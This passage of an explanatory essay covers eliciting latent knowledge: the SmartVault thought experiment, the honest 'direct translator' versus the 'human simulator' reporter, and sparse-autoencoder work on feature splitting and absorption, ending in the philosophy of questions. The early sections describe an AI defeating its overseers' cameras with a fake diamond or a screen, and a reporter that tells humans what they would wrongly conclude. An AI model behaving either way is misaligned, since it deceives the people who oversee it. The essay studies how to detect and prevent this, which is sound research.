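# Choosing granularity when reporting a model's latent knowledge in human terms

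## What is a reporter, and what would it translate?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its human questioners cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and worked through it using a story about a diamond in a vault. They considered systems that learn to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Such a system may learn a lot about events off camera because those events affect the footage, but a person who looks only at the footage will miss them.

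One way to get this information is to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. But ordinary language can describe the same situation at many levels of detail. A diamond can be in the country, in the vault, on its pedestal and two centimetres left of the pedestal's centre, all at once. A reporter that could give any of these answers has to give one, and its designers need a reason for choosing it.

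### The vault and its predictor

The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

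Many of the candidate sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted footage would look as good as if nothing had happened. More cameras would help somewhat, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat the extra cameras too, and partly because they disliked the prospect of an owner always adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

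The predictor, however, must contain some information about the tampering. If a fake screen will produce the picture, a model that predicts the picture correctly by accounting for the screen has some internal trace of it. This is the sense in which a predictor "knows" things. The 2021 report doesn't formally define knowledge, but it lists some informal signs of it, including that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and that this improves the model's predictions.

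The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and returns an answer. If the answer is "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

### Two reporters that agree in training

To say what a good reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with a rule that gives the probability of each node's values based on the values of the nodes it depends on. They grant that a real neural network will be much messier, but they think a training method that fails in this simple case already has a serious problem. The predictor fixes the nodes that represent the earlier footage and the planned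 actions, computes the probabilities of the other nodes' values, and uses these to predict the later footage. Those other nodes can be very high-level ("Is the diamond in the room?"), very low-level (the voltage on a particular wire) or anything in between.

The intended reporter is the direct translator. For each node in the human's net, it has a function that computes the node's value from some of the predictor's nodes. It then answers from the nodes the human would have consulted. The feared alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's reasoning on them, and returns what a person would have concluded. If a robber gets away with the diamond but the video appears to show the vault stopping him, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

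Developers can label training examples only where people can tell what happened, and on those examples the two reporters give the same answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this problem as a theorem that a training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on getting models to generalise to stronger oversight than they had in training, still explains ELK by contrasting the two reporters.

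Most of the 2021 report is about how to get the first reporter instead of the second. Even if somebody manages this, it is still unclear what the direct translator should translate into.

### The map c

Christiano had written the idea down more formally in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A human world-model there has four parts:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world as the human pictures it, for instance some rigid objects and how they move about over time;
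- P, a probability distribution over those histories, which covers both what the world is likely to contain and how things in it tend to behave;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos;
- O, a function that gives the observation each history would produce.

The AI's world-model has the same form, with S′, P′ and O′ in place of S, P and O. The two models share only the observations Ω. The human may think of a bag as holding a definite number of objects, while the AI represents small parts that join and separate. Or the human may treat "tree" as a basic category, while the AI sorts plants some other way.

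Two functions connect these models to questions. The first, Answer, takes a question and a probability distribution over the human's histories and returns a reply in natural language. One of Christiano's examples is a reply about a cat which was in the room until recently but has probably just left. The second function is the translation map c, from S′ to S, which takes each history in the AI's terms to a history in the human's terms. For a question q and an observation ω, the reply that Christiano wants is then

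IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The formula reads from the inside out. The AI starts from its own histories s′, keeps those that would have produced the observation ω, and weighs them by its own probabilities. The map c converts the result into a distribution over human histories, where the probability of each human history s is the total probability of the AI histories that c sends to s. Answer turns this distribution into words.

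The human simulator's formula leaves the AI's histories out altogether:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Christiano compares the two using a pair of histories. In one, a real cat is in the room, and in the other, somebody has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c sends the real cat to the human's idea of a real cat and the hack to the human's idea of a hack. The simulator uses only the video, so it in effect sends both to the human's idea of a real cat.

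Even the intended map loses information. Suppose that the AI's model includes bacteria and the human's does not. Then c drops all the information about which bacteria live where, and keeps only that Alice is sick and that sickness is unpredictable. Christiano asks whether such losses could hide something that matters, such as tiny machines quietly taking control of events. He tentatively thinks they probably do not pose a fundamental problem, because events that people cannot understand become a problem only through consequences that people do understand. This view concerns safety and leaves open how much detail c should drop when the human could have understood more.

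*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's notice announcing its 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### An easy case, and why it is easy

The 2021 report describes one such map in some detail. The human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with possible values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value represents what is there. The translating function loops over the positions to find the diamond, then sets the human's node to the option that covers those coordinates. For example, it translates a very distant position as "Out of the country".

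Nobody would seriously dispute this map, because the human's list of options came first and translation only requires sorting coordinates into bins. (A robber who is still inside the vault with the diamond in his pack fits two of the entries, but a human can settle that by deciding which entry takes priority.) If the human instead asks where the diamond is without supplying a list, the coordinates support an answer that names the country, the building, the shelf or the millimetre. These are all human concepts, and the answers could all be true. The loop over positions works equally well for any of them, so the predictor's net doesn't help the designer choose.

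Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", and no precise account of why one should expect such functions to exist at all. They offer a picture instead, in which the predictor's net makes good predictions because it corresponds somehow to reality, as does the human's, so direct translation should go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. This picture is attractive, and it counts against the human simulator, which goes through the footage instead. But it does not determine the granularity of the translation. The diamond's being on the pedestal and its being in the vault are both facts about reality, so a translation that goes through reality could report either.

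They did not need to close this gap for their purposes, because they were looking for cases in which a training method clearly fails, and in those cases the right answer is also clear. For the same reason, they considered only questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer, a restriction they call narrow elicitation.

The predictor's model is finer than the human's in the coordinates example, but a designer filling in c for a real system cannot assume that this will always be so. The 2021 report also imagines an AI whose description is coarser than the human's, because it makes long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology without reference to what any individual believes. A function from S′ to S has to pick exactly one human history for each AI history, so here it would have to make up details about individuals, unless the designer lets c return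 a spread of possibilities or gives the human side a coarser vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a third kind of mismatch, which is too messy to call either model higher-level. Two world-models can therefore fail to match in ways other than scale, though mismatches of scale arise even when everything else goes well. Such mismatches would matter less if a network's own concepts came at a single natural scale, but feature splitting is a reason to doubt that they do. In feature splitting, one learned concept gives way to several narrower ones when researchers fit a larger dictionary of concepts to the same network.

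### Partitions and granularity

The mathematical idea of a partition makes "scale" more exact. A partition divides a set of possibilities into cells so that each possibility lies in exactly one cell. Merging cells gives a coarser partition, called a coarsening, and splitting cells gives a finer one, called a refinement. The finest partition gives each possibility its own cell, and the coarsest puts them all in a single cell ("the diamond is somewhere"). The granularity of a description is how finely its partition divides the possibilities.

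A translation map c partitions AI histories, putting two in the same cell whenever it sends them to the same human history. The distinctions between cells are exactly those that survive translation. Choosing c therefore means choosing both how to divide the AI histories and which human description to attach to each cell. The function Answer can coarsen the partition further, since a reply of a few words rarely uses everything in the distribution behind it. Christiano takes both S and Answer as given, so the formula for IntendedAnswer already contains two choices of granularity.

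An illustration, with invented numbers, will be useful from this point on. A predictor has taken in the footage and the planned actions, and it gives these probabilities for where the diamond now is:

| Location | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pedestal | 0.35 |
| Robber's van | 0.25 |
| Warehouse | 0.20 |
| Abroad | 0.20 |

Of the four locations, only the pedestal is inside the vault, and the diamond could not be anywhere else in the vault. The four locations form a partition. Merging the van, the warehouse and abroad into "outside the vault" gives a coarser partition with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65. Merging the pedestal, the van and the warehouse instead gives "in the country" at 0.80 and "abroad" at 0.20. Both two-cell partitions are coarser than the original table, but neither is a refinement of the other because they group the locations differently. Granularity is therefore not quite a single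 scale from coarse to fine, and a designer who has decided to use two cells must still choose how to group the locations.

People easily mistake granularity for uncertainty. Uncertainty is how the predictor spreads its probability over the cells, whatever the cells are. A reporter may say that the diamond is "abroad" because its designers settled on broad answers, even though the predictor has the exact street address, or because the predictor has no information about which country it is in. A listener cannot tell which from the reply. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, can mislead in a similar way. It is about 1.96 bits for the four locations and about 0.93 bits for "in the vault" against "outside the vault" (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The coarser description looks much more certain, although the predictor has the same information in both cases.

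Error is different from coarseness. If the diamond is in the van, "outside the vault" is coarse but true, while "in the warehouse" is finer but false. The human simulator's failure with the hacked camera is an error in this sense. It merges two histories that the AI distinguishes, one with a real cat and one with a fake, but a reporter that merged them and answered "the camera shows a cat" would have said nothing false. The error is to report "there is a cat in the room" for both histories.

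Friedl and colleagues distinguish two ways an answer can go wrong. They call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model. If a predictor is mistaken about the diamond, a reporter that passes the mistake on is honest but not truthful. Both definitions assume that the system and its questioners share the same variables, each with its list of possible values, and Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside the case in which they do not. They ask what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. The diamond question is a milder version of this problem, because every candidate answer corresponds to something in the model and only the list of answers is missing. The list of four in the table is no more basic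 than the others. A predictor that stores what is at each (x, y, z) position has no entry for "warehouse". The 0.20 in the warehouse row is a sum over many positions, and anyone who drew the warehouse's boundary to include the loading bay, where the van might be parked, would get a different number from the same predictor.

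## Do a network's concepts come at one natural scale?

A trained network might have its own set of concepts at a definite level of detail. If the predictor does, a reporter could adopt that level, and its designers would not have to decide where the warehouse ends. Researchers have looked for such concepts mainly in language models, which predict the next piece of a text, and they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to do so.

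### A dictionary of any size

When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, the layer's activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in the space of activations and a rule for how active it should be on a given input. If x is the vector of activations, fᵢ(x) is the activity of latent i (never negative) and dᵢ is its direction, the SAE's reconstruction of x is

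x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b,

where b is a constant vector. Training looks for the directions and rules that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)),

averaged over a large body of text. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to explain each input with little total activity and so, usually, with few latents. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents. After training, people read the passages on which a latent is most active and give it a name.

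The researcher picks m, the number of latents, before training, and nothing in the objective adjusts it. The choice affects what the latents respond to. In one example of feature splitting, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64.

Some researchers conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested that conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). With a canonical set, a reporter would not have to choose a scale.

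### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Their dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, each twice the size of the one before. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model.

To test whether the small dictionaries were complete, the researchers inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the stitched version includes it twice, so the experimenter should swap the old latents for the new ones. There were too many combinations to test, so the researchers classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at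 right angles. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Reconstruction error was higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, by 0.589 for the smaller dictionary and 0.293 for the larger. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that adding all the novel latents reduced the error by about 10%.

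A reporter that relies on a small dictionary will therefore miss some subjects altogether, because the latents for them are missing, rather than say something true but vaguer about every subject. The error also doesn't indicate a size at which to stop. It falls from 2.72 for the smallest GPT-2 dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, without leveling off abruptly. The first doubling cuts it by 18% and the last by 6%.

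Leask and colleagues tested atomicity with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 SAE, and about four meta-latents were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such lists were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It picked correctly 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

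The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. So a large dictionary both splits and combines the concepts of a small one. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one to describe the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no information that the six lack.

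These decompositions are incomplete, since the meta-SAE accounts for only 55.47% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. Shi and colleagues also point out that reconstructing directions does not test how the network behaves. The "Einstein" direction lies close to a sum of simpler ones, but that doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its concept of Einstein from them.

Dictionaries of the same size agree much better with one another. When Leask's team trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starting points, 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other at the 0.7 threshold. But matching by direction is one choice among several. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can share a direction and never be active together, or be perpendicular and always be active together. (For the two smallest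 GPT-2 dictionaries the two measures agreed closely above a similarity of 0.5, so the choice probably made little difference there.)

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit the task, and try several. They concede that their methods don't identify a canonical set of units or the right size for a given task. They also acknowledge that they studied only two models and none of the very large dictionaries.

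### Why "short" does not start with S

Splitting alone would do a reporter little harm. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one latent responds to tokens that start with a lowercase l and another to those that start with a capital L. A reporter could still answer "Does this word start with L?" by checking whether either latent is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this example, along with a kind of splitting that is much harder to undo.

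Researchers prompted a model with a few words and their first letters, then gave it a new word and asked for its first letter. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the letter from the activations at the new word, and looked for latents that did the same. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a classifier's positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But this latent did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for "short" and its variants activated instead.

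The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main S latent, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to Gemma's activations. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, Gemma's preference for the correct letter fell sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer mattered. Gemma therefore had and used the information that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary represented it in the "short" latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

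A reporter that used only the S latent would output that "short" does not start with S. In SmartVault terms, this is an error rather than a coarse answer. The designers could not fix it by asking for less detail, because the gap is in the broad latent. They would have to find every narrow latent that had absorbed part of the broad one.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues took the tokens whose first letter the probe got right and counted those on which the letter's own latents were inactive and a single other latent represented the letter instead. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate across letters reached about 0.35 in some dictionaries. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including some for two other language models. The count probably misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature,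 or in which the main latent is only weakened. But it also depends on hand-set thresholds, nobody has estimated its false-positive rate, and it covers only first letters. The rates are good evidence that absorption is widespread in this task, but they don't estimate how often a latent for "the diamond is missing" would fail.

A small calculation shows why training favours absorption. Let w₁ be the network's direction for "starts with S" and w₂ its direction for "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S". Suppose that the activations are w₁ with probability 0.20 (some other S word), w₁ + w₂ with probability 0.05 (the word "short") and zero otherwise. Consider two dictionaries with two latents each:

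- The plain dictionary has one latent with direction w₁ and one with direction w₂. On "short" both have activity 1, so the expected sparsity penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30.
- The absorbing dictionary has one latent with direction w₁, which is silent on "short", and one with direction w₁ + w₂. On "short" only the latter is active, so the expected penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25.

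Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the absorbing one has the lower loss for any positive λ. Chanin's team prove this for intermediate cases too. The penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur, p₁₀ is the probability that only the broad one does, and δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises.

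The penalty would stay below 0.30 even in the many SAEs that require directions of length 1. Because w₁ + w₂ has length √2, the absorbing latent would need an activity of about 1.41 on "short", for a penalty of about 0.27. Absorption can also occur when the narrow feature sometimes appears without the broad one. In a simulation where this happened 5% of the time, the broad feature's latent dropped to about two-thirds of its usual activity whenever both features were present.

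### Whose scales are these?

The calculation needs only one broad feature, one narrow feature and a sparsity penalty. Splitting and absorption may be side effects of the tool, so they don't by themselves show that a network's concepts exist at many scales.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that they largely are. He derives conditions that any optimal solution to the training objective above must meet, whatever rule computes the latents' activity. These conditions imply that no latent is active only when another latent is. Because every labrador is a dog, a dictionary with one latent for dogs and one for labradors cannot be optimal unless their directions coincide. Training can avoid this conflict by replacing the "dog" latent with one for each breed, which is splitting, or by narrowing it to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own, which is absorption.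 In both cases the resulting categories exclude each other, even if the network itself has a general concept of a dog.

Dorrell also shows what happens as the dictionary grows. Suppose that an input needs two latents at right angles, with activities 3 and 4, so its sparsity penalty is 7. A new latent that points straight at the input can reconstruct it alone with an activity of √(3² + 4²) = 5, which reduces the penalty to 5. If there are spare latents, adding one like this always lowers the loss. In the limit, every ray of data gets its own latent, where a ray is a half-line that starts at the constant vector b. Inputs on the same ray differ only in strength, and inputs very close to b need no latent. A bigger dictionary trained on this objective therefore does not tend to converge on the network's true features, even if they exist.

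Dorrell acknowledges that his conditions are necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient, and that they ignore the particular rule a standard SAE uses to compute activity. Still, they seem to describe real SAEs. In a GPT-2 Small SAE, he found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which suggests that a dictionary's divisions depend on its training text as well as on the network.

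Splitting can also occur when the data contain no hierarchy. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, generated points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so that there were two features, one for each cloud. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents still achieved a lower total of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents fit variation within each cloud, but that variation is noise that nobody would want a reporter to translate.

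These results weaken the case for many scales, but they don't establish that there is only one. Dorrell asks whether splitting shows that networks do not encode hierarchies, and answers that it probably doesn't, since the objective would split a hierarchy anyway. For the same reason, splitting cannot show that a network does encode one. Large dictionaries certainly capture some real structure that small ones miss. Gao and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's activations with random noise of the same dimension, and found that a larger dictionary reduced the reconstruction error far faster on the real activations. The comparison doesn't show how the network divides up that structure, however.

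The work on SAEs therefore supports a weaker premise than the one this topic usually starts from: no dictionary size can be singled out as the network's own, and making the dictionary bigger will not find one that can. The experiments above leave open whether the network has a privileged scale that SAEs fail to detect.

### Dictionaries that keep several scales

If the training objective causes absorption, researchers can change it. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, trains several nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the design, which Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the input on its own, then the first and second groups together, and so on. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in a later one. If the S latent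 doesn't fire on "short", the first group reconstructs the input less accurately, because it has no "short" latent to compensate. Training therefore discourages this kind of absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less splitting and absorption than other designs.

A reporter with such a dictionary could give broad answers from the early groups and detailed answers from the later ones. But the designers choose the number and size of the groups. Shi and colleagues note that the nesting builds in a hierarchy but does not establish that the model uses it.

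Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, go further and link individual latents, so that a child latent can be active only when its parent is. They also show why this link is not enough. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was active whenever any of three other latents was. Two of the three were special cases of time, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent happened to be very slightly active. Another latent had no discernible meaning but was active on about 20% of all tokens, so by activation alone it counted as the parent of almost everything. Cao's team therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. They train a probe for that concept and check that both parent and child point the same way as the probe.

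This is a better test of whether "dog" is the general case of "labrador". The added requirement stops a reporter from moving from the political latent up to its supposed parent, which would have turned a statement about Republicans into one about the time of day. A reporter must still choose a scale, though, and a tree also restricts which scales can appear together. In the diamond example, the warehouse is part of both "outside the vault" and "in the country", neither of which contains the other. Each latent in a Tree SAE has exactly one parent, so only one of these broader answers can be above "warehouse".

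### When the concept is a curve

All of these dictionaries represent concepts as separate entries, but some quantities in a network vary continuously. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model keeps count of characters. Shi and colleagues describe their finding as a low-dimensional curved manifold, with the activations moving along it as the count rises. The model's computation manipulates this curve. A dictionary represents the curve with separate latents, each of which responds to a range of nearby counts.

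Suppose the count runs from 0 to 100. Ten latents could cover stretches of about ten characters each, and twenty latents could cover stretches of about five. A reporter that read the first dictionary might output "between 30 and 40", and one that read the second might output "between 35 and 40". Both sets of boundaries come from the dictionaries, not the network. The same problem arises with the predictor that stores what is at each position (x, y, z), but here researchers found the continuous quantity inside a real language model.

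Years give a similar result. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and examined curved families of concepts such as years, days and temperatures. Using more latents to describe a curve kept improving the description long after there were enough to span the curve's dimensions. Most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to a year's decade and others that responded to its last digit. Both are reasonable ways to group years, but neither grouping is a finer version of the other.

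It is less certain how much a network relies on such shapes. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it correctly answers only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about days. In two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they copied the part of the activations that contains the circle from one prompt to another. This reproduced most of the effect of copying the whole layer, which is much better evidence that the information there matters. Even so, the models may not compute with the circle itself. Prieto and colleagues showed that a network can form a similar circle just by fitting twelve correlated features, one for each month, into a small space.

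If the curves are genuine, they are the most direct evidence for the premise, because they concern the network and not only the dictionary. They also show that a network can have a single natural representation without having a natural list of answers. A curve limits how fine an honest answer can be, because the network cannot reliably distinguish two counts that lie very close together on it, but it doesn't single out any coarser division as the right one.

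### Three ways to find the model's own scale

A designer who still hopes to find a scale native to the model could look for it in how concise a description is, in how the network behaves, or in the network's vocabulary.

One way to decide when to stop splitting latents is to minimize the total length of a message that records all the activations. The message has to include the dictionary, the active latents for each token and corrections for reconstruction errors. A larger dictionary shortens the corrections but takes more space itself, so the total is shortest at some intermediate size. The sparsity penalty leaves out part of this length. In most of the GPT-2 dictionaries, about 43 latents are active on each token, so if all latents are equally common, each doubling of the dictionary adds about 43 bits per token just to identify them.

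The best dictionary size depends on how much text there is to describe. A direction in GPT-2 Small's activations consists of 768 numbers, so at 8 bits per number, each additional latent makes the dictionary 6,144 bits longer. If splitting a latent in two saves a net half a bit each time it is active, the split recovers those bits after 12,288 uses. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 is used 30,000 times in a sample of 300 million tokens, which is enough to justify the split, but only 3,000 times in a sample of 30 million, which is not. The best size can therefore differ between samples even though the network is the same. It also depends on how precise the sender needs the corrections to be.

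A reporter built on this principle would describe common events in detail and rare ones vaguely, which is the opposite of what we want for the SmartVault. If thefts are rare in the data, the shortest description may merge the van, the warehouse and abroad into a single entry for unusual events, which might also include a camera fault.

A behavioural rule would instead count two internal states as the same if exchanging one for the other leaves the network's output unchanged. This would remove distinctions that only the dictionary makes. In one model, Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a single direction that had almost no effect on the output, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the output used two. Martin-Linares and Ling estimated how much each latent in the broadest group of a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B affected next-token prediction. They kept the smallest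 set that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect, retrained the SAE around it, and repeated the cycle seven times. This left a core of 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000.

The figure of 197 depends on the 90% threshold and on the decision to consider only the broadest group, so it is not a fixed count of the concepts that matter to the model at that layer. Grouping latents by effect can also produce different groups from grouping them by direction. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two latents with perpendicular directions can change the output in the same way, because later layers may map both directions to the same place.

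The behavioural rule causes a worse problem for eliciting latent knowledge. The SmartVault's predictor outputs footage. If the footage would always be the same whether the diamond was in the warehouse or abroad, the rule merges the two cases, and the reporter can say only that the diamond is outside the vault. The rule also merges a real diamond with a fake one if they would look identical in every frame the predictor might have to predict. This erases the distinction that Christiano and colleagues wanted the reporter to reveal. A designer could protect the distinction by adding outputs on which the two cases differ, but would have to know in advance which distinctions were worth protecting.

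The last candidate is the set of concepts that a model is disposed to put into words. In a July 2026 report, described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for every token in a language model's vocabulary. Each direction captures the change in a given layer's activations that would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce that token then or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. With the best 16 directions, the first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept.

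The word part was small but had a large effect. In a task where the model had to generate a category, the researchers swapped the word part of one concept for that of another, and the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. It appeared in only 5% when they swapped the remainder instead, and in 88% when they swapped the word directions themselves. Shi's team found no replications of these results, and the models are proprietary. The researchers call their choice of 16 directions somewhat arbitrary.

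A reporter that used this method would name the tokens whose directions were strongest, for instance "diamond", "van" and "stolen". It would not need to invent a human vocabulary, since the model already has one. But anything that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own, and the SmartVault's predictor has no vocabulary because it produces images. Even in a language model, the method finds what the model is disposed to output, and for a model trained on human writing, that may be what a person would have concluded, which is again the human simulator's answer. A vocabulary also contains words at many levels of detail, so if the model is disposed to output "vehicle", "van" and "white" about the same object, the reporter must still choose among them, perhaps based on what the human asked.

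## Should the question decide how fine the answer is?

People usually ask a reporter something specific, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, rather than for everything the predictor knows, and the wording of the question indicates how much detail they want. So perhaps the reporter doesn't need a scale of its own. It could divide the possibilities as the question does, calculate how much probability the predictor gives each part, and report the result. The network's concepts could then be at any scale, or at several, as long as the reporter could sort them into those parts.

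### A question as a partition

This proposal fits a well-known account of what questions mean. The philosopher C. L. Hamblin took the meaning of a question to be the set of its possible answers. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, use complete answers, which partition the possibilities into cells. Two possibilities are in the same cell if the question has the same complete answer in both. A yes/no question has two cells. "Who is sick?", asked about three people, has eight, one for each combination of sick and healthy people.

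Hamblin's answers can overlap, since "Ann is sick" and "Bill is sick" may both be true. But if the question is where a single diamond is, and the places on the list do not overlap, at most one answer can be true.

Partitions also let us define exactly when one question is part of another. *Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) uses a definition on which a question Q contains a question R if every cell of R is a union of cells of Q. "What date is it?" contains "What month is it?", because anyone who knows the date can work out the month. Similarly, "Which of the four places is the diamond in?" contains both "Is it still in the vault?" and "Has it left the country?".

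### Is belief relative to a question too?

Some philosophers argue that belief is relative to a question. If they are right, it may be a mistake to look for a single description of what the predictor believes and then decide how finely to report it.

Seth Yalcin defended this view in "Belief as Question-Sensitive" (2018), and Mandelkern states it formally in a course handout, *Mind & Language* (2026). In Yalcin's model, a state of belief assigns to a question the cells that the believer has not ruled out. The person believes a proposition, relative to that question, if it is true throughout those cells. The state may assign nothing to a question that the person has never considered. In one of the handout's examples, from Robert Stalnaker, an absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it but has overlooked the chauffeur. If he thought of the chauffeur, he might change his mind. Yalcin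 can say that the detective has settled the question "the butler or not?" but not the question "the butler, the chauffeur or neither?".

Hoek treats a belief as an answer paired with a question, and holds that people act on a belief when they face a choice that raises its question. He supports this with a case in which Juliet finds a note that somebody called, with a phone number so smudged that she can read only the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him. When nobody answers the door, she tries to phone him but cannot remember the last four digits. She can answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", although the same fact would answer both.

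If a predictor has a node for every position in space, a reporter can read one node to find out what is at a given position, but it has to search through all of them to find the diamond. Both answers come from the same information, but finding the diamond takes far more work, and a reporter that does well on the easier question may still fail on the harder one.

The philosophical view is controversial. Mandelkern thinks that Yalcin's cases all concern awareness, so a simpler model might explain them. In that model, people have ordinary beliefs, but we can ascribe a belief to someone only if they are aware of the relevant question. He also gives a case that may favour Yalcin. If William believes that he will not fight a war with France, "William believes he will not fight a nuclear war with France" still sounds false to some people, whereas the simpler model would make it neither true nor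 false. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, object that Hoek's account still credits people with too many of the logical consequences of their beliefs, which is the problem it was meant to solve, and that it ties belief to action too rigidly.

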